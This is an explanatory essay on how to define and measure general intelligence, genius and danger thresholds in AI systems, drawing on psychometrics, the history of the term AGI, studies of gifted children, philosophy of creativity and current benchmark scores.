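# What would count as genius in an AI system, and how to set and measure a threshold of general intelligence

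## Three different lines: general intelligence, genius and danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs about as well as a human across many kinds of mental task, including unfamiliar ones, though people disagree about the exact standard. Superintelligence means one that outperforms the best humans across nearly all mental tasks. People also ask whether an AI model could be a genius, a word that covers exceptional ability, achievement and originality. Developers and governments ask when a model is capable enough to need special safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who may use it.

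Everyday arguments about whether a model is "smart enough" treat three questions as one, though a system can cross the line for any one of them without crossing the other two. The first is whether the system is as general as a person, which matters to an employer who wants to know how much human work it could take over and to a government whose policy papers mention AGI. The second is whether it matches the most exceptional people, which matters to anyone who hopes it will discover what no human has. The third is whether it can do something that calls for safeguards, which matters to the developer who is about to release it.

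A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any mathematician but can do nothing else. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes the first large language models (the kind of program behind today's chatbots, which learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text) as "barely articulate" but general, since a user could ask them about almost anything and get some kind of answer. A model trained only on genetic sequences could cross the danger line if it could propose changes that make a virus spread more easily. It could not hold a conversation or plan a holiday, and nobody would call it a genius, but its developer would have good reason to restrict access to it.

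Language models, too, can become dangerous before they become general. According to METR's *AGI*, a 2025 overview by a nonprofit that tests AI models, systems short of AGI could already produce milder forms of the risks people associate with AGI. In one of its examples, raters preferred the latest models' plans for making chemical and biological weapons to those of PhD experts 72% of the time.

### Level and breadth

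The calculator and the early chatbot differ in level and breadth. Level is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Breadth is how many kinds of task it can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) bases a widely used scheme on these two dimensions, which it calls performance and generality. In that scheme, AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is a narrow "virtuoso".

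The two dimensions are less separate than they look. Morris and colleagues define generality, in the wording that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes, as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. So breadth has no value until someone names the level. Suppose a tester scores a system on $N$ tasks and writes $p_i$ for the percentage of a human comparison group that the system beats on task $i$. Its breadth at level $t$ is the share of tasks on which it reaches that level:

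$$B(t) = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } p_i \ge t}{N}$$

If a system is tested on ten tasks and beats 60% of people on eight of them, 99% on the ninth and 10% on the last, then $B(50) = 0.9$ and $B(99) = 0.1$. The system is broad by the standard of the average person and narrow by the standard of the exceptional one, so two people who disagree about whether it is "general" may both be right if they are using different standards.

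The formula also depends on the list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a performance claim is only as general as its task set, which the party making the claim chooses and can later enlarge or shrink. The formula also has no natural point at which narrow becomes general. Morris and colleagues use only those two categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead grade breadth in five levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) traces that choice to their criticism of the two-way split.

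Testing a system on a long list of tasks can still mislead if someone built the system to fit the list. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" made by combining the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others, and it would not necessarily apply what it had learned in one field to another. The definition of general intelligence therefore has to include unfamiliar tasks.

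Chess shows how easily people mistake high skill at one task for broad ability. MIRI recalls that leading researchers in 1958 thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and that the mathematician I. J. Good still saw grandmaster-level chess as a signpost to "ultra-intelligence" in 1976. But the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s could only play chess.

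### Why a threshold needs a purpose

Level and breadth vary by degrees. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, assumes that intelligence is continuous and has many dimensions. A continuous scale has no natural step at which to draw a line. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Musser interviewed, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

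An arbitrary threshold can still be useful, as the drink-driving limit shows. Drivers' reflexes don't suddenly worsen at the legal limit. Legislators chose it by weighing accidents against inconvenience, and many countries set a lower limit for bus drivers because their mistakes can do more harm. Where a threshold should be set depends on its purpose, so different purposes call for different thresholds.

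The same reasoning separates the three lines for AI. If a regulator sets the danger line too high, a harmful ability gets out before anyone has prepared for it. If the line is too low, a harmless model faces precautions it doesn't need. The first mistake is usually worse, so a safety threshold should sit some way below the level at which serious harm becomes likely. An employer who wants to hand over a job to AI needs to know how the system compares with the people who do that job now, and how reliable it is on an ordinary day. Average people and ordinary days are nearly irrelevant to a question about genius. A single score with a single cut-off cannot serve all these purposes. The computer scientist Pei Wang makes a similar point about law in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying it is "simply impossible" for a regulation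 to fit every definition of AGI.

### Intelligence, and the psychologists' *g*

Intelligence has no agreed definition either. In 1986, two psychologists surveyed two dozen experts and got two dozen definitions. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) recount this survey in *Defining intelligence*, then propose their own definitions. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully through perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to do the same through computational algorithms.

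"Maximal" means that the definition concerns the best someone can do, not what they usually do. "Novel" matters more, because it distinguishes intelligence from skill gained through practice. Gignac and Szodorai cite two students who trained themselves to repeat long strings of digits. A typical adult manages about seven; after some 250 hours of practice, the students reached 68 and 82. They had developed expertise, and researchers have found that such training hardly improves performance on other tasks. In one study, practice with digits did not even help people remember letters.

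Gignac and Szodorai also give an operational definition, one that states how to test whether a term applies. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring. Standardized means that every test-taker gets the same instructions and conditions, and veridical scoring means that there are right answers on which experts agree. In 2024 they judged that, by this standard, AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, much more clearly than intelligence, because developers often train them on the material in the tests.

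That verdict is now more than two years old, and newer tests give more weight to novelty. Novelty is central to general intelligence and to original discovery but not to danger, because a model that had merely memorized a working recipe for a pathogen would be just as dangerous despite having shown no intelligence in Gignac and Szodorai's sense.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a technical sense as well, and it is not the sense in which AI companies use it. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He explained the pattern by a single underlying factor, *g*. The arithmetic is simple in an idealized case. If every pair among $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the one combination of tests that best captures the differences between people accounts for this share of the total variance:

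$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With ten tests and $r = 0.45$, about the average that Gignac and Szodorai report for real tests, the share is about 50%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40–60% as typical of human test results.

*g* describes how abilities correlate across a population. As Krakauer stresses, it is not a count of a person's abilities, and studying one person cannot reveal it. It remains open whether *g* is also a real thing in the mind, such as mental energy or speed. Some theories derive the same correlations from many separate, overlapping processes. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural".

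AI systems show a similar pattern. Krakauer compared 19 language models on five tests and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance, though this is partly because later models are better at everything. Gignac and Szodorai would reserve the term AGI for such a shared factor. Their proposal is consistent, but it cannot supply a threshold, because a shared factor can appear among weak systems as readily as among strong ones (researchers have reported one in dogs). Finding one therefore does not show whether a given model has reached the level of a person. From here on, general intelligence has its ordinary meaning, the capacity to perform well across many kinds of mental task, including unfamiliar ones.

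### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or have skills the job did not require. This definition fits Gubrud's worry about a war machine that could run without people.

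In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", and Goertzel asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the term again, suggesting "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says its echo of the *g* factor was part of its appeal, but concedes that "general" is a problem because no real intelligence is totally general. The name appealed to researchers who felt that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed the field. Others found it insulting. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that it split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else.

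These early uses were about breadth at least as much as level. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel still mainly requires that a system handle situations quite different from those its creators anticipated. Elsewhere the required level has risen. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar puts AGI at the point where a machine outperforms the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. When the term is stretched that far, the line for generality and the line for genius become the same, and a listener learns very little from the claim that a model "is AGI" until the speaker says which was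 meant.

### From a word to a test score

Most claims about AI ability rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of school mathematics word problems, gives a point for each exactly correct answer, and is used as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers mostly report scores as if they were the ability itself.

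*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exam which forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score on it does not predict how well a model will handle awkward ones. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the articles describing these benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

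Only 32% compared the models with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Without a baseline, a score of 70% could be far above or far below human ability.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model memory and tools and formats its inputs during a test. Burnell and colleagues compare the effect to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator, but they still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use. The choice of harness can change a score greatly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), written after executives at NVIDIA and OpenAI had declared that AGI was here, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the test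 organizer's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

### The strongest models in December 2026

The leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to scores collected by AGI Society, the slightly earlier GPT-6 Astra achieved 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not on a common scale, so we cannot tell from them alone where Astra is weakest compared with people. In September 2026 OpenAI also published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of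 the most famous open questions in mathematics. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it. AGI Society notes that what several systems can do together is not evidence of what any one of them can do.

### The order of decisions

Anyone drawing one of these lines, or judging a claim that a model has crossed one, does best to start by defining genius, because ability, achievement and originality call for different evidence. The next step is to choose which humans to compare with and how to combine scores on many abilities into one judgment. After that, the task is to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, extend a scale beyond the best humans, and test for original discovery. All of this has to come before weighing an announcement that general intelligence has arrived and asking who should decide. The danger line requires separate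 decisions. A regulator must first choose which models to examine, commonly by the amount of computation used in training, then set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, and finally set one for AI that can automate AI research.

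## Choosing what "genius" means: ability, achievement or originality

The American Heritage Dictionary gives at least two definitions of genius. One is a score of 140 or more on an IQ test, and another is an extraordinary capacity for imaginative creation, original thought or discovery, like that of the greatest figures in an art or science. Meeting the second definition may take a lifetime, but the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton notes in Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* (2018) that a two-year-old can meet the first just by doing what three-year-olds do.

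The creative definition also combines how much a person has accomplished with how new the work was, although either can occur without the other. Separating them leaves three accounts of genius, based on ability, achievement and originality, and each would require different evidence from an AI system.

### Ability: a rank in the population

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton treated mental ability, like height, as following a bell-shaped curve across a population. This let him express a person's ability as a rank. He used the word "eminent" only for men who had reached a position that about one man in 4,000 reached.

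No mental tests existed in 1869, so Galton used fame to measure ability in *Hereditary Genius*, arguing that "high reputation is a pretty accurate test of high ability". The book traces the relatives of judges, statesmen, commanders, scientists and poets to show that ability runs in families. Its purpose was eugenic, as Galton wanted to breed a more gifted population through "judicious marriages". Reputation is weak evidence of ability, because a judge's son inherited connections as well as whatever talent he had.

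Lewis Terman of Stanford University replaced reputation with a test score. In 1916 Terman published the Stanford-Binet, an American version of a French test for schoolchildren. It compared the tasks a child could do with the age at which children usually manage them:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{actual age}}$$

A five-year-old who could do the tasks of a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 200.

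In 1921 Terman began looking for California schoolchildren in the top 1%. Teachers named the three brightest children in their class and the youngest. Those children took a group test, and the most promising went on to the Stanford-Binet. The youngest child in the class was slightly more likely to qualify than the one the teacher thought brightest. Terman and Oden (1947) report in *The Gifted Child Grows Up* that the final group had 1,528 children. The cutoff was an IQ of 140, though the researchers admitted some children who scored 135 to 139. The 1,070 who qualified on the Stanford-Binet had an average IQ of 151, and 77 of them scored 170 or more.

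*Reverse engineering genius* (Simonton, 2016) traces the dictionary's figure of 140 to this study. Terman and Oden called the cutoff "purely arbitrary". They chose it to capture the top 1% and did not assume that children above it were potential geniuses.

The children did well. When they were about 30, Time's *Terman's Kids* reported that half the men had entered professions, while others in the group included a fox farmer and a policeman. The group had also written dozens of books and taken out more than 80 patents. Terman sometimes helped them. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* describes a letter he sent to the authorities on behalf of a boy he had never met. But nobody in the group won a Nobel Prize or became as famous as Freud or Piaget.

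Two boys whom Terman tested and left out of his study later won Nobel Prizes in physics. William Shockley shared the 1956 prize with two colleagues for work on the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won in 1968 for work that included the hydrogen bubble chamber, a device for studying elementary particles. Since the early 1990s, critics have cited both cases in criticizing Terman's study and IQ tests.

Terman's failure to select future Nobel laureates is weaker evidence against IQ tests than it seems. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated his search through 168,000 candidates and found that he was unlikely to catch a future laureate, because Nobel Prizes are extremely rare and his cutoff was very high. Suppose a child who scores in the top 1% is 20 times as likely as the average child to win a Nobel Prize. The top 1% then supplies only a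 fifth of all laureates, and the chance that two laureates both come from the other 99% is $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64%. A test can therefore be a strong predictor and still miss most future laureates.

On the ability account, a machine is a genius if it outscores nearly everyone in a stated human population on a suitable set of tests. This is the easiest of the three standards to check, but it is also the one Shockley and Alvarez failed, at least at Terman's cutoff.

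### Achievement: a record of work

In *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses*, Terman's graduate student Catharine Cox (1926) began instead with people who were already famous and estimated their childhood IQs. She took 301 names from the top of an existing list that ranked eminent people by the space they occupied in reference works. Her sample included 192 creators and 109 leaders, with Napoleon ranked first and the writer Harriet Martineau last.

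Raters read biographers' accounts of each person's early years and compared them with what ordinary children do at the same age. Terman had already used this method on Galton, who at four wrote to his sister that he could read any English book and recite 52 lines of Latin poetry. The intelligence test's standard for an average four-year-old was to name a key, a knife and a penny. Terman concluded that Galton's IQ had been close to 200.

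Cox found that more eminent people tended to have higher estimated IQs. *Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain*, a later analysis of 282 of her subjects, found the same, but the relationship is only moderate. The Venetian historian Paolo Sarpi had an estimated IQ of 195 and ranked 242nd in eminence, while the estimates for Copernicus and Cervantes fell below the top 2% of scores. Cox concluded that people with high intelligence and great persistence become more eminent than people with the very highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence.

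Cox thought the true values were well above these IQ estimates, and corrected for this only in part. The estimates are also somewhat circular, because a child who composed music at five gets a high estimate for the same talent that later made him famous. Simonton adds in Nautilus that many of the estimates depend on skills that are rare even among adults, so they are not on the same scale as Stanford-Binet scores.

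Simonton's own research on creative careers adds the role of chance. He found that people who produce the most masterpieces also tend to produce the most failures, and that the proportion of hits does not rise or fall systematically over a career. He calls this the equal-odds rule, and explains it by creators' inability to foresee which of their ideas will succeed. In its simplest form, if each attempt independently has a chance $\rho$ of being a major success, the chance of at least one success in $T$ attempts is

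$$1-(1-\rho)^T$$

If $\rho$ is one in 10,000, a hundred attempts give a 1% chance of a major success and 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance. Two creators with the same $\rho$ can therefore have very different reputations because one made more attempts. This matters a great deal for machines, which can make attempts much faster than people.

The best evidence on whether very high ability leads to achievement comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people. Most of them took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at about 12 or 13. Because the exam is meant for people several years older, it can distinguish among very able children when ordinary tests often cannot.

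*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) divides more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into four equal groups by SAT score. Over 25 years later, the top group had more doctorates, patents, publications and high incomes than the bottom group. Riot IQ, which sells IQ tests, gives the ratios of the top group to the bottom group in *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial Than Moderately High Intelligence* as 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents, 2.31 for an income in the top 5% and between 4.55 and 4.97 for publications.

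Riot IQ describes these figures as "times more likely", but Lubinski and Benbow identify them as odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. For instance, if 20% of the bottom group earned doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that about 47% of the top group did. That is 2.4 times the bottom group's rate, which is still a large difference between two groups of very bright children.

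The study also followed 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) asked whether such people have unusual potential or whether ability stops mattering beyond some point. Lubinski and Benbow later reported that 44% of the group had earned a doctorate, compared with under 2% of the general population. They also reported that 15% held a patent and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university.

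These are impressive careers, but a doctorate or a patent falls far short of what Cox meant by eminence. The study shows that more ability makes achievement more likely even at the very top of the ability range, but not that ability is enough for genius. Most of these 320 people had neither a patent nor tenure.

If genius means achievement, an exam score alone does not make a person or a machine a genius. An AI would need a body of finished work that experts judge important.

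### Does creativity stop depending on IQ above 120?

A popular idea in psychology is that intelligence helps creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. If this threshold hypothesis were true, raising an AI system's general ability past some point would do little for its creativity.

The threshold hypothesis began as a misreading of J. P. Guilford, a pioneer of creativity research. Guilford suggested that a high IQ is almost necessary for producing many varied ideas but does not guarantee it. On a graph of creativity against IQ, the points would then fill a triangle, because people with low IQs would all have low creativity and people with high IQs could have any level. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) explains that later researchers turned this into a different claim, that the line relating creativity to IQ bends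 at a particular IQ. Guilford looked for such a bend and did not find one.

Some researchers have found a threshold, though rarely at the same IQ. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, tested 568 Chinese children aged 11 to 13. They found a threshold at an IQ of about 109 for the number and variety of ideas, and at about 117 for their originality. Weiss and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a threshold at 85, 100 or 120, depending on how the researchers scored creativity, but none for creative achievement. In their own two samples, of 456 and 438 people, Weiss and colleagues found no threshold with any of three statistical methods, and they recommended dropping the idea.

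*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (June 2026) is a much larger test, covering 9,358 students in Hong Kong aged 6 to 20. The students solved abstract visual puzzles and listed as many uses as they could for an everyday object such as a newspaper. The relationship between IQ and the number of ideas had no significant bend at 120. The best-fitting bend was at 102, and above it the number of ideas still rose with IQ, but just over a quarter as fast as below it.

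Even the evidence for a bend at 102 is weak. The bent line fits only slightly better than a straight one after adjusting for its extra complexity. The average IQ in the sample was about 120, so probably only about a tenth of the students scored below 102. The bend also moved with age, from about 110 in children under ten to about 95 in the oldest teenagers. The task, thinking of many uses for a newspaper, also involves only a very modest kind of creativity.

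Lubinski and Benbow reject the threshold outright. They argue that a fair test needs an exam hard enough to distinguish among people at the top, a large sample, rare accomplishments as the outcome, and decades of follow-up. Studies that meet these conditions show that ability continues to matter. Lubinski (2025), in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, repeats the conclusion and points out that the top 1% contains over a third of the range of ability. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* takes a compromise position, arguing that how much intelligence helps depends on a person's other characteristics, such as openness to new experience.

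The evidence on real-world achievement is clearly against a cutoff at an IQ of 120. Results from tests of idea generation are more compatible with diminishing returns. All of this evidence comes from people, so it doesn't show that the same curve holds for language models.

Differences between kinds of ability also matter, and a single overall score would hide them. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports that a young person's overall ability predicts how much they will achieve, while their relative strengths in mathematical, verbal and spatial reasoning predict the field. Lubinski and Benbow describe a group of 563 participants whose mathematical and verbal scores at 13 explained 10.5% of the variation in the field of their creative work by age 48. Adding spatial ability raised this to 18%.

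### Originality: Kant and Boden

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant described genius as the inborn talent that "gives the rule to art". For Kant, a genius makes something that nobody could have made by following existing rules. Nonsense can be original too, so the work must also be exemplary, meaning that others can take it as a standard. The maker cannot explain where the ideas came from or teach someone else to have them.

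Kant applied the term "genius" only to the fine arts. He did not consider Isaac Newton a genius, because Newton could set out every step of his discoveries for others to follow, while Homer could not have done so for his poems. By Kant's standard, no AI could become a genius by proving theorems.

Most people today would call Newton a genius, and there is a good reason to extend the definition to science. A proof shows why a result is true, but not how anyone came to think of it. The extended definition would require that no known method led to the discovery, even if anyone can check the result afterwards. A result that a computer finds by working through a finite list of possibilities would not qualify, however useful it was.

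Following rules does not by itself disqualify a computer program from genius. A neural network runs on rules of arithmetic, and none of them is a rule for writing a good sonnet, just as the chemistry of Homer's brain was not a rule for writing epics. Kant's contrast between genius and imitation is a more serious obstacle, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human work. But human artists also learn from other people's work, so the useful question is how far a particular result goes beyond what the model learned from.

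In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished psychological creativity, which produces ideas new to the person who has them, from historical creativity, which produces ideas nobody has had before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself a theorem that the ancient Greeks knew is creative only in the psychological sense. For Boden, an idea must also be surprising and valuable to count as creative.

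AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, shows both kinds. It learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It rediscovered standard sequences of moves that human players had developed over centuries, which were new to the program but not to the world. Later it preferred variations that human experts had not known.

AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it no human games, so it was easy to tell what was new to the program. This is much harder with a language model, because its training data may have included the answer or something close to it. An apparent discovery could then be recall, which is not creative in either sense. Researchers have to search both the published record and the training data, or use a model whose training data ends before the discovery, as in the Einstein test.

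Boden also distinguished three ways of having new ideas: combining familiar ideas, exploring the possibilities within an existing style or theory, and changing the rules of that style or theory so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The third is closest to what Kant meant by genius. An AI that proved a hundred open conjectures with standard techniques would have an astonishing record of achievement without ever having changed the rules of a theory.

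### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

The best-known use of the word in AI comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an essay of 2024 and sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would have the following properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
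- It has all the interfaces of a person working remotely, such as text, video, mouse and keyboard control and internet access, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10–100 times human speed.
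- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Only the Nobel comparison and the remark about skill concern intellect. The other properties concern access, autonomy, speed and number of copies. A system running as one slow copy with no internet connection could still be a genius, and a million fast, tireless clerks would have most of these other properties without being geniuses.

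Amodei puts them together because the essay is about danger, and a million fast copies that can act on their own are more dangerous than one slow copy. But a reader who wants to know whether a model is a genius should set aside its speed, autonomy and number of copies.

Press coverage blurred the distinction further. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) appeared in Fortune under a headline that every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei had asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, as a thought experiment about the risks. The definition itself mentions only "millions" of copies.

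A million copies of one model do not amount to a million different geniuses. The equal-odds arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but the copies share the same training and may all miss the same idea. If they do, running more of them adds little.

### Can anyone test for "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner"?

As it stands, the phrase is not an operational definition. The Nobel Prize in physics rewards a particular discovery or invention. The committee doesn't test the winner's intelligence, and a laureate may be no better than their colleagues at anything else. Simonton writes in Nautilus that the laureates James Watson and Richard Feynman both had IQ scores too low for Mensa. If IQ were the measure, someone with a score too low for Terman's study could still be smarter than some Nobel Prize winners.

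Amodei's list of fields is also a problem, because it includes programming, mathematics and engineering, which have no Nobel Prizes. No laureate is outstanding in every field he names, so a system that matched a different laureate in each would already be unlike any person who has ever lived.

There are two ways to turn the phrase into a test, and they measure different things. The first measures ability. A tester could give laureates and an AI the same new problems, with the same tools and enough time, and have experts judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. The tester would have to name the fields and the winning margin beforehand. If the two sides were equally good, the AI would win 15 or more out of 20 independent contests only about 2% of the time, so such a result would be fairly strong evidence that the AI is better at solving problems someone else has chosen, over days or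 weeks. The work that wins a Nobel Prize often takes years and begins with choosing the problem.

Alternatively, a committee could judge whether an AI's discovery is as important as those that have won the prize. This tests achievement and fits Amodei's examples better, which include proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem already meets the standard for theorems. But one great discovery in mathematics does not show that a system is better than a laureate in biology, and critics don't agree on how to score a novel.

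### What does not carry over to machines

Some of what people rely on when they call a person a genius has no clear equivalent in a machine.

Galton's account depends on rarity. If we rank AI models only against each other, the best one is always a genius, however weak it is. Ranking each copy separately would mean that a brilliant model stops being exceptional once its developer runs a million copies. Only a ranking against people makes sense, and the result depends on which people we choose.

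An AI model also has no biography. Cox could compare a child's accomplishments with those of other children of the same age, but a model has no childhood or mental age. A biography also helps show what a person had read before having an idea, and whether they persisted when the work went badly. For a model, the nearest substitute is a record of its training data and of every attempt it made, which usually only the developer has.

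Peer recognition is a poor guide to genius in AI for now. Reputation takes decades to settle, but developers replace their models within months. An AI's discovery may also get attention because an AI made it, or because a company with a commercial interest announced it. Experts can correct for this bias by judging the work without knowing who or what produced it.

Credit for an AI's work is also hard to assign, because people choose the problem, build the harness, decide how many attempts to pay for, and pick out the promising results. Human geniuses have help too, as Shockley's shared prize shows, but we can at least ask their colleagues who did what. An AI's developer should publish the prompts, the human corrections and the number of failed attempts, and then test the system without the human hints. If it can't do comparable work, the achievement belongs to the team.

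The table sets out what would count as evidence for an AI under each account.

| Account of genius | Evidence from an AI that would count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Scores above nearly everyone in a stated human group, on new and varied tests that are hard enough to separate the best people | The AI may have seen the questions before. High scores do not guarantee important work, and a strict cutoff can exclude people who go on to do it, such as Shockley and Alvarez. |
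| Achievement | A body of finished work that experts judge important without knowing who made it, with a full count of attempts and a record of human help | A huge number of attempts can produce a success by luck. Publicity can inflate a reputation, and the decisive idea may have come from a person. |
| Originality | A valuable result that is absent from the training data and the published record, that no known method would have produced, and that others can build on | Recall can look like invention. Novelty alone may be worthless, and experts may need years to see whether an idea has changed their field. |

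## Choosing which humans to compare with and how to combine abilities

Anyone who claims that an AI system has reached the human level has chosen a reference person whose performance the system has to match and a rule for combining results on many abilities into a single verdict, even if they have stated neither. Changing either can turn a pass into a fail for the same system. AGI Society points out that the NVIDIA and OpenAI executives who declared in September 2026 that AGI was here gave no definition or test.

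*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against five families of definition. The claim holds only if AGI means performance on tasks. It fails under three other families, including the one that measures how efficiently a system learns, and the evidence is inconclusive under the economic definition. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result illustrates how much the definition matters but is not an independent measurement.

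### Workers, skilled adults and the well-educated adult

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The comparison is presumably with the people who do that work now, but the charter doesn't specify whether a system has to beat the average worker or the best one. It also doesn't explain how to measure "most". Suppose care work takes up 60% of a country's working hours but earns 40% of its wages, and office work accounts for the rest. A system that outperforms people only at office work would meet the definition if we count wages, but not if we count hours.

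The work that counts as economically valuable also changes over time. When a machine can do a task cheaply, the price of the task tends to fall, and often its share of the economy does too. An AI that could do everything people were paid for in 2018 might still not outperform humans at most of the work that is valuable ten years later.

Morris and colleagues have two other objections to the charter. Some abilities that we associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. An economic standard also seems to require that somebody put the system to work, although law or ethics may prevent that even when the system can do the job. They would count the ability itself. OpenAI's latest statement of principles, *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), does not replace the charter's definition. It repeats the company's mission of ensuring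 that AGI benefits all of humanity without defining AGI.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels that instead compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The table lists the levels with the examples the researchers chose at the time.

| Level | Standard on a task | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
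|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
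| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

To reach a level in the general column, a system has to meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The early chatbots were Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but they remained Emerging overall because they fell short on most other tasks.

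The word "skilled" makes this scheme harder to pass than it looks. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of adults have a skill, and that a system beats a fraction $q$ of them along with everyone who lacks the skill. The fraction of all adults that it beats is then

$$1 - s + sq$$

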